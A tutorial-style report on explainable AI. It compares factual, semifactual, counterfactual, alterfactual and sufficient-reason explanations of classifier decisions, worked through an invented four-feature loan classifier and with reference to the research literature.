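# Factual, semifactual and counterfactual explanations of classifier decisions

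## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the three kinds of explanation

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A lender might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and a hospital might use one to sort scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Many accurate classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers have looked for ways to explain single decisions without retracing the computation. This report covers three kinds of explanation. A factual explanation uses actual facts to explain a decision, for example by pointing to a similar case with the same outcome. A semifactual explanation describes an altered input that receives the same decision ("even if"), while a counterfactual explanation describes an altered input that receives a different one ("if only").

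The input to a classifier is a list of features, which are recorded properties such as income or the number of missed payments. Classifiers commonly combine the features into a single number, the score, and then compare the score with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of body mass index, a score calculated from two features by dividing weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres. A doctor who regards everyone with a score above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using the index as a classifier with a threshold of 30.

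A person devised the formula for the body mass index, but in machine learning an algorithm works out the formula from training examples, which are past inputs paired with the correct answer, such as whether a borrower repaid. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the best rule is to approve whenever repayment is more likely than not. A lender that loses more from a default than from a lost customer should set a higher threshold.

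### A small loan classifier

An invented classifier with four features supplies the worked numbers from here on. Its score is

score = 0.1 × income − 0.1 × loan − missed payments − postcode flag

with income and loan in thousands. The postcode flag is 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everybody else. The classifier approves an application if the score is 0 or more. No lender's data lie behind the weights, which are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Two applicants, Ana and Ben, differ only in their payment records.

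| Feature | Allowed range | Effect on the score | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 20 to 80 | +0.1 per thousand | 40 | 40 |
| Loan (thousands) | 1 to 40 | −0.1 per thousand | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 0 to 5 | −1 each | 3 | 2 |
| Postcode flag | 0 or 1 | −1 if the flag is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | −8 to 7.9 | | −2 | −1 |

Ana's score is 4 − 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and Ben's is 4 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the classifier refuses both.

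The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. For the loan classifier, these are the applications that score exactly 0, which still count as approvals. Multiplying the formula by ten shows that, for approval, income must exceed the loan by at least 10 thousand for each missed payment, plus another 10 thousand if the flag is 1. Ana's income exceeds her loan by 20 thousand, but with her record she needs 40 thousand. Ben's income also exceeds his loan by 20 thousand, but he needs 30 thousand. Both are refused, and Ben is closer to the boundary.

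On a chart of income against loan, for people with Ana's payment record and postcode, this boundary is a straight line. A neural network's boundary can bend, and the region for one class can have hollows or be split into separate pieces. This affects explanations because a change that brings one applicant closer to approval may take another further away.

### Explaining one decision after the fact

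Anyone can read the loan classifier's rule from its formula, but few trained models are this easy to understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights.

One answer to this is to build a model that people can understand from the outset. The other is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains a decision after the model is trained and leaves the model unchanged. Post-hoc explanation works for almost any model, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the explanation is an output of the explanation method and may not match how the model reached its decision. A post-hoc explanation of Ana's refusal is therefore a claim about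 the classifier that can be wrong.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Transparent AI* (2025) makes the usual distinction between global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, and local ones, which concern a single prediction. For the loan classifier, "One missed payment counts against an applicant as much as having 10 thousand less income" is global because it holds for every applicant. "No permitted loan amount would have led to approval" is local because it is true of Ana but false of Ben, who would have got a loan of 10 thousand. The three kinds of explanation are mostly used locally. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) observes that most existing counterfactual methods deal only with individual instances, though it also defines global counterfactuals.

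### Three explanations of Ana's refusal

Suppose Ana asks why the lender turned her down. A factual answer would be, "We also refused Ben, who has your income and asked for the same loan." This supports the decision with a real case whose outcome is known. A factual explanation could also list the contribution of each feature (4 points gained from income and 6 lost through the loan, the missed payments and the flag) or state a rule that Ana's application satisfies.

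A semifactual answer would be "Even if you had asked for only 1 thousand, we would have refused you." With a loan of 1, the score is 4 − 0.1 − 3 − 1 = −0.1, still just short. The change is the largest the allowed range permits, and it affects only one feature. This fits the definition in Aryal and Keane's *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), which says that a semifactual has the same prediction as the original, differs from it on a key feature (ideally just one), stays close to it on all the others, and is plausible given the data. The formula cannot show whether people like Ana ever apply for 1 thousand, so that would have to be checked in the lender's records.

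A counterfactual answer would be, "If only you had missed one payment instead of three, we would have approved you." The score is then 4 − 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a statement of the values that led to the actual result and the different values that would have led to another, with every other variable held constant. Ideally it changes as little as possible, which requires a way to measure the size of a change. Ana would also have reached 0 with an income of 60, and the classifier does not determine whether two fewer missed payments are a smaller change than 20 thousand more in income.

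Examples of semifactual and counterfactual explanations often change the same feature, which can mislead. Aryal and Keane imagine a person who is refused a loan of $70,000. Their counterfactual is that a request for $68,000 would have succeeded, and their semifactual is that even a request for $10,000 would have failed. Both can be true of one applicant only if the lender sometimes penalises people for asking for less. Ben's case is consistent, although both explanations change the size of his request. Even if he had asked for 11 thousand, the classifier would have refused him (score −0.1), and if only he had asked for 10 thousand, it would have approved him (score 0), so the decision boundary lies between those two requests.

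Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that counterfactuals have a widely used formal definition, but semifactuals have no universally accepted one. Some researchers look for the largest change that leaves the decision the same. Others identify semifactuals with minimal sufficient reasons, which are smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. The two ideas are connected in Ana's case. Even a request for the smallest loan would have been refused, so her income, missed payments and flag together guarantee refusal whatever amount she asks for. No two of her four values are enough to guarantee it, so these three form a minimal sufficient reason.

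Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, add the requirement that a semifactual move the input towards the decision boundary without crossing it. This seems right, because a request for 40 thousand would also have left Ana's refusal in place, but that would surprise nobody. Mertes and colleagues use a separate term, "alterfactual", for changes to features that have no influence. The loan classifier gives weight to all four of its features, so changing any single one of them would not produce an alterfactual.

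### Where the three kinds came from

Factual and semifactual explanations of classifiers grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that handles a new problem by retrieving similar past ones. A past case can be both the basis of a prediction and the explanation for it. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* with a system that predicted blood-alcohol levels. Explanations based on similar cases scored significantly better than those based on rules.

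A year later Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, argued that a case lying between the person in question and the decision boundary can be more convincing than the most similar case. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, explain the idea with an example of two friends in a bar. One wants to persuade the other not to drive home. She could mention a convicted driver who had drunk just as much, but it would be more persuasive to mention one who weighed the same, had eaten as little, and was over the limit after drinking less.

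Cummins and Bridge also report an earlier test in which an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest case in eight of nine comparisons. One expert and nine comparisons are little evidence, but the exception fits the idea because the nearest case in that comparison was identical to the query.

Ben has this relation to Ana. He missed fewer payments and the classifier refused him too, so the factual explanation that cites him already partly suggests that Ana would have been refused even if she had missed fewer payments. Researchers at the time spoke of *a fortiori* arguments, and *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) traces semifactual explanation in AI back to them.

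These early systems mostly explained predictions made from stored cases. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) extended the approach to models whose workings the user cannot see. The method creates many slight variations of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions to find which features matter near that input. It then retrieves a training case that resembles the input on those features.

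Counterfactual explanations came instead from work on European data protection law, in which Wachter and colleagues borrowed from philosophy the idea of the closest possible world where things turn out otherwise. In their example, a person with an annual income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered them the loan if they had earned £45,000. They argued that someone who wants to act on a decision needs to know which facts it depended on, but not the system's internal logic. The closest precedent they found in machine learning was David Martens and Foster Provost's work on classifying documents, which looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as "adult".

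Researchers took up the proposal quickly. Aryal and Keane (2023) cite a survey that counted 350 papers on counterfactual explanation, while their own search for work on semifactuals across AI, philosophy and psychology found 62 core papers.

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, brought the three kinds of explanation together. They took the word "semi-factual" from psychology, where researchers had studied "even if" thinking for decades, and applied it to neural networks that classify images. Their method, PIECE, finds features of an image that would be unusual in another class and changes them, one at a time, to values typical of that class. Stopping just before the network switches its answer gives a semifactual, and continuing across the boundary gives a counterfactual. The factual explanation is a similar image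 from the training data. In one of their examples, the loop of a handwritten 9 opens until the figure looks more like a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9.

### What access each kind needs

Someone explaining a classifier may have access to any of three things: queries (submitting inputs and seeing the decisions), the training data, and the model's internals, such as its weights. *ReasonX* (2026) follows the common usage in which methods that use the internals are "model-specific" and methods that don't are "model-agnostic". According to *Transparent AI*, model-specific methods are generally more precise, while model-agnostic methods apply to more kinds of model.

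An outsider can confirm two of Ana's three explanations with queries alone. Resubmitting her application with a loan of 1 thousand gives a refusal, and resubmitting the original with one missed payment gives an approval. Queries cannot confirm the factual explanation, because they can show that the classifier would refuse a person like Ben, but only the lender's records can show that such a person exists. The method of Cummins and Bridge uses only a store of past cases, while the one by Nugent and Cunningham needs both the training data and queries. A factual explanation that lists the contributions of features does not need past cases, because a method can estimate the contributions by changing the input and observing the output.

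Finding a good counterfactual is harder than confirming one, and the access it requires to the classifier depends on the search method. The phrase "without opening the black box" describes the position of the person who receives the explanation, but the search that Wachter and colleagues propose usually requires access to the model's internals in practice. It relies on a differentiable model, one for which a computer can calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. For models that are not differentiable, such as decision trees, Artelt and colleagues note that evolutionary methods are the common choice. These methods generate many candidates, keep the better ones and vary them again, so they need only the classifier's outputs.

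Semifactual methods differ even more in the information they require. Aryal and Keane (2023) describe one that needs only the stored cases and their classes. It searches the dataset for an instance of the same class that differs as much as possible from the applicant on one feature while matching on the others. At the other extreme, PIECE uses the network's internal activations, the training data, and a second network trained on the same data to generate images.

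For any kind of explanation, claiming that an altered input is realistic also requires data. The loan classifier returns a decision for an income of 20 thousand, a loan of 40 thousand and five missed payments even if no one has ever applied with those values.

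## Choosing the kind of explanation for the question asked

An explanation can be true without answering the question. Suppose Ana asks a lender whether her postcode counted against her. The lender could truthfully reply that it would have approved her if she had missed one payment instead of three, but she still wouldn't know whether her postcode mattered.

The kinds of explanation also differ in how many inputs they cover. A counterfactual or semifactual concerns one altered input, so a single query to the classifier can confirm it. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision, so it covers every input that shares those values. A single query can refute it, but confirming it usually takes a proof.

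### Values that fix the decision

Let κ be the classifier, v the person's input and S a set of features. The person's values on S are a sufficient reason for the decision if

κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that matches v on all the features in S.

A set of feature values that guarantees the classifier's decision is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call these "abductive explanations" and treat them as answers to "Why?" questions.

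Ana has exactly two, the one already given and one other. We can find both by holding three of her values fixed and giving the remaining feature its most favourable value.

| Values held fixed | Free feature | Best value | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, missed payments, postcode | Loan | 1 | 4 − 0.1 − 3 − 1 = −0.1 | Refuse |
| Income, loan, missed payments | Postcode flag | 0 | 4 − 2 − 3 − 0 = −1 | Refuse |
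| Income, loan, postcode | Missed payments | 0 | 4 − 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 | Approve |
| Loan, missed payments, postcode | Income | 80 | 8 − 2 − 3 − 1 = 2 | Approve |

The classifier would still refuse the application if only the loan amount or only the postcode took its best value, so {income, missed payments, postcode} and {income, loan, missed payments} are both sufficient. Changing only missed payments or only income to its best value would reverse the refusal, so every sufficient reason must include both of those features. They are not sufficient by themselves, because a loan of 1 thousand and an unflagged postcode would together have raised the score to 4 − 0.1 − 3 − 0 = 0.9. The two reasons are therefore the only minimal ones.

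Testing only the best value of each free feature works here because increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction. In a neural network with a curved decision boundary, a moderate value may change the decision even if an extreme one doesn't, so a proof of sufficiency has to cover every value of the free features.

Both reasons are true, but only one includes the postcode, so a lender who preferred not to discuss postcodes could truthfully give Ana the other. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define the "complete reason" for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined with "or". Ana's complete reason is her income and missed payments, together with either her loan amount or her postcode. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason, so they would not say that the classifier refused Ana because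 of her income, loan amount and missed payments. They also prove that if a decision has even one minimal sufficient reason that includes a protected attribute, the classifier makes a biased decision about somebody, though not necessarily about this person.

The decision about Ana has only two reasons, so it is easy to list them all. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that the number of reasons can be exponential, which makes listing them all impractical.

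A person outside the lender may also be unable to identify a sufficient reason even when one exists. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, imagine a classifier that accepts a conference paper which is significant, original and anonymous, but unclear. As far as an observer knows, the rule could be "anonymous, and either original or clear", or it could be "anonymous and significant". Both rules accept the paper, but the reason is originality with anonymity under the first and significance with anonymity under the second, so the observer knows the decision but cannot name a reason for it. Ana is in this position if she has only the letter of refusal.

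### How "why" and "why not" are connected

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if no other features changed. Ana needs 2 more points to reverse her decision. Raising her income to 80 thousand would add 4 points and a clean payment record would add 3, so either feature is enough by itself. The smallest loan would add only 1.9 points and an unflagged postcode 1, but together they would add 2.9. Ana's contrastive explanations are therefore {income}, {missed payments} and {loan, postcode}.

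Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that the contrastive explanations and the minimal sufficient reasons determine each other. Each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning it shares at least one feature with each of them and would stop doing so if any of its features were removed. Likewise, each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient reasons.

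Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with one of them, all the features in that contrastive explanation would be free to vary, and varying them could change the decision that the sufficient reason is supposed to guarantee. Conversely, if a set of fixed features overlaps every contrastive explanation, no combination of the remaining features can change the decision.

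Ana's case shows this duality. Her three contrastive explanations are {income}, {missed payments} and {loan, postcode}. The smallest sets that overlap all three are {income, missed payments, loan} and {income, missed payments, postcode}, which are her two minimal sufficient reasons. In the other direction, the smallest sets that overlap both of these reasons are the three contrastive explanations.

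A developer who has every explanation of one kind can therefore work out every explanation of the other kind, but a single explanation gives much less information. Ana could not tell from {missed payments} alone whether her postcode mattered, or from {income, missed payments, postcode} alone that a better payment record would have been enough.

### How much a change guarantees

A contrastive explanation identifies features but not the values that would change the outcome. Ben was refused with two missed payments, so one fewer missed payment would not have been enough for Ana. She may suppose it would have been if she is told only that her payment record could have changed the outcome.

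*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) calls such sets "necessary reasons" and describes them as ones that will flip the decision "if changed appropriately". A feature with only two values can be changed in only one way. For other features, Amgoud and Cooper object that the explanation guarantees only that some successful change exists, and they conclude that it is then of no use to a human user. That conclusion is too strong, because Ana would still learn that a different payment record alone could have changed the decision, though not how good a record she needed. She could also tell from the absence of {loan} from the list that a different loan amount alone could not have changed it.

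Sufficient reasons stated as exact values have a similar weakness, and *A New Class of Explanations* proposes more general forms for features with many values. Ana's reason {income 40, loan 20, missed payments 3} does not show what would happen at an income of 45 thousand. It would be more informative to use ranges and say that the classifier refuses anyone with an income below 50 thousand, a loan of at least 20 thousand and three or more missed payments, whatever their postcode.

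*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends contrastive explanations by specifying the new feature values and guaranteeing the resulting decision. Its "conjunctive counterfactual" has three parts: the features to change and their new values, the features that must stay as they are, and the rest, which may take any value without affecting the new decision. The method first finds a contrastive explanation and an altered input that receives a different decision. It then finds a minimal sufficient reason for the new decision that includes the changed features. The other features in that reason must stay fixed.

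Ana's altered input, with one missed payment, scores exactly 0. Her income and loan must stay the same, but her postcode is already at its least favourable value, so it can vary. The explanation becomes "If you had missed one payment, with the same income and the same loan, we would have approved you whatever your postcode." An ordinary counterfactual would not include "whatever your postcode".

A larger change can make the guarantee cover more cases. If Ana's income rose to 60 thousand, her loan and payment record would both have to stay fixed. At 80 thousand, only her payment record would have to, because even the largest loan and a flagged postcode leave the score at 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. The method therefore has an optional step that moves the altered input further from the boundary.

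Guarantees for real models can require holding many features fixed. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. The median explanation changed one feature and held seven fixed for models built from decision trees, or 17 for small neural networks. The datasets had about 27 features on average, so a guarantee with 17 fixed features may cover few people besides the one who asked. An alternative is to list every counterfactual that changes as few features as possible. Among the tree-model cases that finished within five minutes, the median list had 19 entries and the longest had 17,697.

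### Requirements that no method can meet together

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no single kind of explanation can meet three conditions at once: always existing, guaranteeing a different decision and using only facts about the person. They state nine requirements, or axioms, for methods that generate counterfactuals, and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every classifier and every input.

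Ana's refusal illustrates one of these impossibility results. No method can answer every query, build each answer from the person's own values, and guarantee that the decision changes whenever all the values named in the answer change, whatever replaces them. No set of Ana's values meets the last condition. Her income, loan and payment record could each change for the worse, and a different postcode would leave her with a score of −1, so she would still be refused.

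A method also cannot always give a non-empty answer, draw it from the person's own values, and give the same answer to everyone who received the same decision. For example, the loan classifier refuses both Ana and an applicant with an income of 30 thousand, a loan of 25 thousand, four missed payments and an unflagged postcode. The two have no values in common, so no non-empty answer could be drawn from both applications.

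Using only new values does not remove the problem. Suppose a classifier approves people who tick exactly one of two boxes, and an applicant ticked neither. Ticking one box does not guarantee approval for everyone, because someone who had already ticked the other would be refused. No set of new values here guarantees approval regardless of the remaining features.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) identifies a related conflict in explanations of whole classes. An explanation cannot in general include every value that matters to a class and also be limited to values that are necessary for the class.

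Every combination of the nine axioms is achievable unless these results or the logical links between the axioms rule it out. Amgoud and Cooper use the axioms to distinguish five types of counterfactual. They call a reason "sufficient" when it is sufficient for a *different* decision, whereas Darwiche and Hirth use the term for a reason sufficient for the actual decision. The "sceptical" types carry a guarantee that the "credulous" type lacks. The examples below measure income and loan in whole thousands because the theory assumes a finite number of values.

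| Type of counterfactual | Claim | Example for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Any input that lacks one of these values gets a different decision | None, because no value is common to all refusals |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Changing all of these values, in any way, changes this person's decision | None for Ana; the postcode for Ben |
| Global sufficient reason | Every input with these values gets a different decision | Income of 80 and three missed payments |
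| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, using only values this person lacks | Income of 70 and two missed payments |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into this person's input changes the decision | One missed payment for Ana |

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. These reasons make the weakest claim of the five, but one exists for every input. "One missed payment" would have been enough for Ana, but it would not help an applicant with an income of 20 thousand who wants to borrow the same amount.

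Amgoud and Cooper also suggest that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because one short statement covers every possible change. They ran no experiment of their own and base this on earlier findings that people like concise explanations. Ana has no necessary reason of either type, so she would need a different kind of explanation.

### Changes that make no difference

Each sufficient reason supports a family of semifactuals, since any change to the features it omits leaves the decision in place. Darwiche and Hirth combine the two in statements of the form "even if …, because …". The part after "because" must be the complete reason for the decision on the altered input. They define this for features with two values, but it carries over to Ana:

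- Even if you had asked for only 1 thousand, we would have refused you, because of your income, missed payments and postcode.
- Even if you had lived elsewhere, we would have refused you, because of your income, loan and missed payments.

The "because" clause answers a question that a semifactual raises. According to Aryal and Keane, people take a counterfactual to mean that the stated change alone produced the new outcome, while a semifactual makes them wonder which other feature was responsible. Ana would ask what was holding her back, if not the size of the loan.

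A semifactual can also suggest that a feature has no influence when it has some. Ana would have been unsuccessful at any address, but she still lost a point for her postcode. Showing that a feature has no influence at all requires an alterfactual explanation, which *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced. An alterfactual changes the irrelevant features as much as possible, to show that they could take any value. If the lender also asked for marital status but the formula didn't use it, an alterfactual would be "No matter what your marital status is, the decision would not change."

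Mertes and colleagues explain why counterfactuals cannot show that a feature had no influence on a decision. A person who learns that a higher income would have made them creditworthy still cannot rule out that their skin colour also influenced the decision. An alterfactual about skin colour addresses that worry directly, but it does not cover proxies such as postcode, which a classifier may still use even if it does not use skin colour.

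Mertes and colleagues define an alterfactual as the altered input furthest from the original that has the same prediction and the same distance to the decision boundary. This definition allows relevant features to change, although the idea is to change only irrelevant ones. For example, Ana's income and loan both matter, but if both rose by 20 thousand, her score would still be −2 and her distance to the boundary would be the same. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but report that in their experiments an unchanged distance was a good indicator that only irrelevant features had changed. For a formula like the lender's, it is safer to vary one feature at a time and check that the score stays the same for every applicant.

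### What people infer from "if only" and "even if"

The form of an explanation also affects what people believe about causes. In *Semifactual “even if” thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) used a story about an Olympic runner who chooses between two legal painkillers. She takes the older drug, suffers side effects and narrowly misses a medal. An earlier study had found that people expected her to feel more regret if the other drug had no side effects than if it had the same side effects. That comparison could not show whether "if only" thoughts had increased the regret or "even if" thoughts had reduced it, so McCloy and Byrne added a condition in which participants were told nothing about the other drug.

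"If only" thoughts led people to judge an earlier event as more of a cause of the outcome and increased emotions such as regret, while "even if" thoughts weakened both the causal judgment and the emotions. *Thinking about What Might Have Been* reports this reduction relative to people who did not think about alternatives.

McCloy and Byrne propose that people keep two possibilities in mind. For "If only she had taken the other drug, she would have been well", they think of what actually happened and of an alternative in which both the drug and the outcome differ, so the outcome seems to depend on the drug. For "Even if she had taken the other drug, she would have been ill", the outcome is the same in both possibilities, so the drug seems not to matter.

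A lender's choice of wording could therefore influence what Ana thinks caused the refusal. "If only you had missed one payment" would strengthen her belief that her payment record caused it, and "Even if you had asked for 1 thousand" would weaken her belief that the loan amount contributed. She would be partly wrong to doubt the loan amount's role, because it belongs to one of her two sufficient reasons. A request for 10 thousand from an unflagged postcode would have succeeded, with a score of 4 − 1 − 3 − 0 = 0.

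Byrne (2019) points out in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that some counterfactuals help people understand better than others. McCloy and Byrne cite findings that people more often imagine undoing actions within someone's control than events outside it, so a counterfactual about missed payments should seem more natural to Ana than one about the postcode.

### The model and the world

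All these explanations describe the classifier. "If you had missed only one payment, we would have approved you" is true because of the lender's formula. It does not follow that Ana would have repaid the loan, or that missing payments causes people to default. She can still rely on the statement as a description of how the lender decides, because the classifier makes the decision.

The situation is different when a classifier predicts an outcome it does not control. Aryal and Keane give the example of a farmer who is told that the crop yield would still be high with half the fertiliser, and suggest that this can change the farmer's belief that more fertiliser means higher yields. But the model only supports the claim that its *prediction* would still be high. If it has learned the wrong relationship, the farmer could halve the fertiliser and get a low yield despite the high prediction.

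Knowing a subject well is not enough to understand a classifier's decisions about it. Mertes and colleagues note that someone with this knowledge may still misjudge the classifier when its decisions do not match reality.

Features also change together in real life, whereas a counterfactual usually changes some and holds the rest constant. Ana might raise her income by taking a job in another town, which would change her postcode, or she might ask for a bigger loan once she earned more. A conjunctive counterfactual states which of these additional changes would leave the approval intact. At an income of 60 thousand, she would still be approved if she moved, but not if she asked for a larger loan. Analysing the formula cannot establish whether a new job would lead her to move.

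### Matching questions to explanations

The answers in this table refer to Ana's refusal unless they mention Ben or applicants in general.

| Who asks | Question | Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which values were enough to produce this refusal? | All minimal sufficient reasons | Income and missed payments, with either the loan or the postcode |
| Developer | Which features does the classifier ignore? | Alterfactual | None of the four |
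| Developer | What guarantees approval for anyone? | Global sufficient reason | For example, an income of 80 thousand with three missed payments |
| Auditor | Would another postcode alone have changed the decision? | Counterfactual if so, semifactual if not | No for Ana, yes for Ben |
| Auditor | Does postcode ever affect a decision? | A minimal sufficient reason that names it | Yes |
| Affected person | Did you treat similar people the same way? | Factual, by a similar case | The classifier also refused Ben |
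| Affected person | What would have got me approved? | Counterfactual | One missed payment instead of three, or an income of 60 thousand |
| Affected person | Would a smaller loan have helped? | Semifactual | No, not even a loan of 1 thousand |

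## Producing factual explanations

Similar cases, rules and lists of feature contributions can all serve as factual explanations of Ana's refusal. Mertes and colleagues reserve the word "factual" for similar cases, as do Kenny and Keane, while Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues also apply it to the rules that their method LORE produces. Lists of contributions are usually called "feature attribution".

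### Similar cases

The simplest procedure is to search past applications for Ana's nearest neighbour of the same class, which is the refused applicant who differs least from her. The result depends on how the lender measures distance. Straight-line distance, with income and loan in thousands, gives a difference of one thousand in income the same weight as one missed payment, although the missed payment changes the score ten times as much.

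Suppose one past applicant matched Ana except for a clean payment record, and another matched her except for an income of 45 and a loan of 25. The classifier approved the first (score 1) and gave the second the same score as Ana, −2. The first applicant is closer to Ana by ordinary distance (3, compared with about 7 for the second). Multiplying each difference by the feature's weight changes the distances to 3 and 0.7, so the second applicant is now closer, which is consistent with the scores.

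Kenny and Keane compare inputs by a neural network's internal activations just before its final layer, because the network has no single list of weights to use for the comparison. In one example, a network mistook a handwritten 6 for a 1. They explained the mistake with the training image that was nearest by this measure among those the network had classed as a 1.

Even a fairly similar applicant may have been refused for a different reason. Suppose the lender has no record of Ben and cites Carl, who had Ana's income and postcode. Carl had no missed payments but asked for 35 thousand, so his score was 4 − 3.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5. His refusal depended on the size of his loan, while every sufficient reason for Ana's refusal includes her payment record. She might wrongly conclude that the lender turns down everyone in her postcode who earns 40 thousand.

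A prototype is a case chosen to represent a whole class, such as a typical refused applicant. It shows what refusals are like in general, but it may be nothing like Ana's application. Mertes and colleagues count prototypes as factual explanations. They also count artificial cases, which some methods generate instead of retrieving real ones, but these cannot show Ana how the lender treated an actual person.

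Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, objects that no example from the same class can show why the classifier didn't make a different decision. Ben's case supports this, because his refusal does not show which of the values he shares with Ana counted against them.

### Rules

A rule does name the features that count. Anchors, a method by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, looks for a short list of conditions that the person meets and that nearly always lead to the same decision. Two quantities describe a rule:

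- Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same decision as the person.
- Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

*MAnchors* (2025) defines the output as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold with high probability. The default threshold is 95%. Computing precision exactly is usually impossible, so the method estimates it by keeping the rule's conditions fixed, varying everything else at random, and recording how often the classifier's decision stays the same. An exact search for the best rule is also too slow. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation for text looks for the shortest rule instead, because shorter rules tend to have greater coverage.

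The loan classifier is simple enough that we can calculate both quantities. Suppose the method draws each feature independently and uniformly from its allowed range, and each condition holds when the feature's value is equal to Ana's or worse.

| Rule for refusal | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more missed payments | 74% | 50% |
| Income of 40 or less | 81% | 33% |
| Income of 40 or less, loan of 20 or more | 94% | 17% |
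| Income of 40 or less, three or more missed payments | 99% | 17% |
| Income of 40 or less, three or more missed payments, loan of 20 or more | 100% | 9% |

Anchors should therefore give Ana the explanation "We refuse people who earn 40 thousand or less and have missed at least three payments." No other rule built from these conditions reaches 95% precision with as much coverage. The rule still has exceptions. Someone with an income of 40, a loan of 5, three missed payments and an unflagged postcode satisfies it but gets the loan, with a score of 0.5.

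The precision also depends on who is in the sample. Among people from unflagged postcodes who ask for 10 thousand or less, the same rule has a precision of 92.5%, below the threshold. A lender that reports a precision should therefore say which inputs it sampled.

LORE instead generates artificial applications similar to Ana's, labels them with the classifier, and trains a small decision tree on the results. The branch that Ana's application follows gives her factual rule, for example "income below 55 and at least two missed payments, therefore refuse". The rule always holds for the tree, but it may not hold for the classifier. This tree ignores the loan amount, so it would refuse an applicant with an income of 54, a loan of 10, two missed payments and an unflagged postcode. The classifier approves that applicant with a score of 2.4.

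### Rules that hold for most inputs and rules that hold for all

The last rule in the table extends one of Ana's minimal sufficient reasons from exact values to ranges, and we can prove from the formula that it holds for every possible application. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes sets of features that fix the decision for all inputs from sets that fix it only within a given sample. The sampled version is much quicker to check, but it gives no guarantee about inputs outside the sample.

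A sample can easily make a rule seem to hold without exception when it does not. Fewer than one in a hundred of the applications that satisfy the 99% rule succeed, so about two in five random samples of 100 such applications would contain no successful ones.

*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports that all the rules from Anchors exceeded the 95% precision threshold, while explanations derived by logic almost always had perfect precision.

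The few per cent of inputs on which a rule fails can matter a great deal if the model is complicated. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the decision. They prove that a rule with a precision below 100% is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. With such a tree, the exceptions can be almost anywhere, so a person cannot use the rule to predict the decision on any particular new input. This is a worst-case result, and they also show that rules are informative about shallow trees.

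### Feature contributions

A rule gives Ana thresholds but does not rank the features it uses. Feature attribution instead gives each feature a weight, but Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) note in *Rules or Weights?* that these weights do not show people how to change a decision.

LIME, also by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for variations of Ana's application, much as Nugent and Cunningham's method does. The model is a linear formula, and the variations closest to her application count most in the fit. If LIME is given the scores, it should recover the lender's weights, because the lender's formula is also linear.

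If LIME uses only the decisions, its result depends on how far the variations spread. Suppose they all keep Ana's postcode, stay within 4 thousand of her income and loan, and change her missed payments by at most one. The best variation scores 4.4 − 1.6 − 2 − 1 = −0.2, so the classifier refuses them all. LIME would then give every feature a weight of zero, wrongly suggesting that none of them matter.

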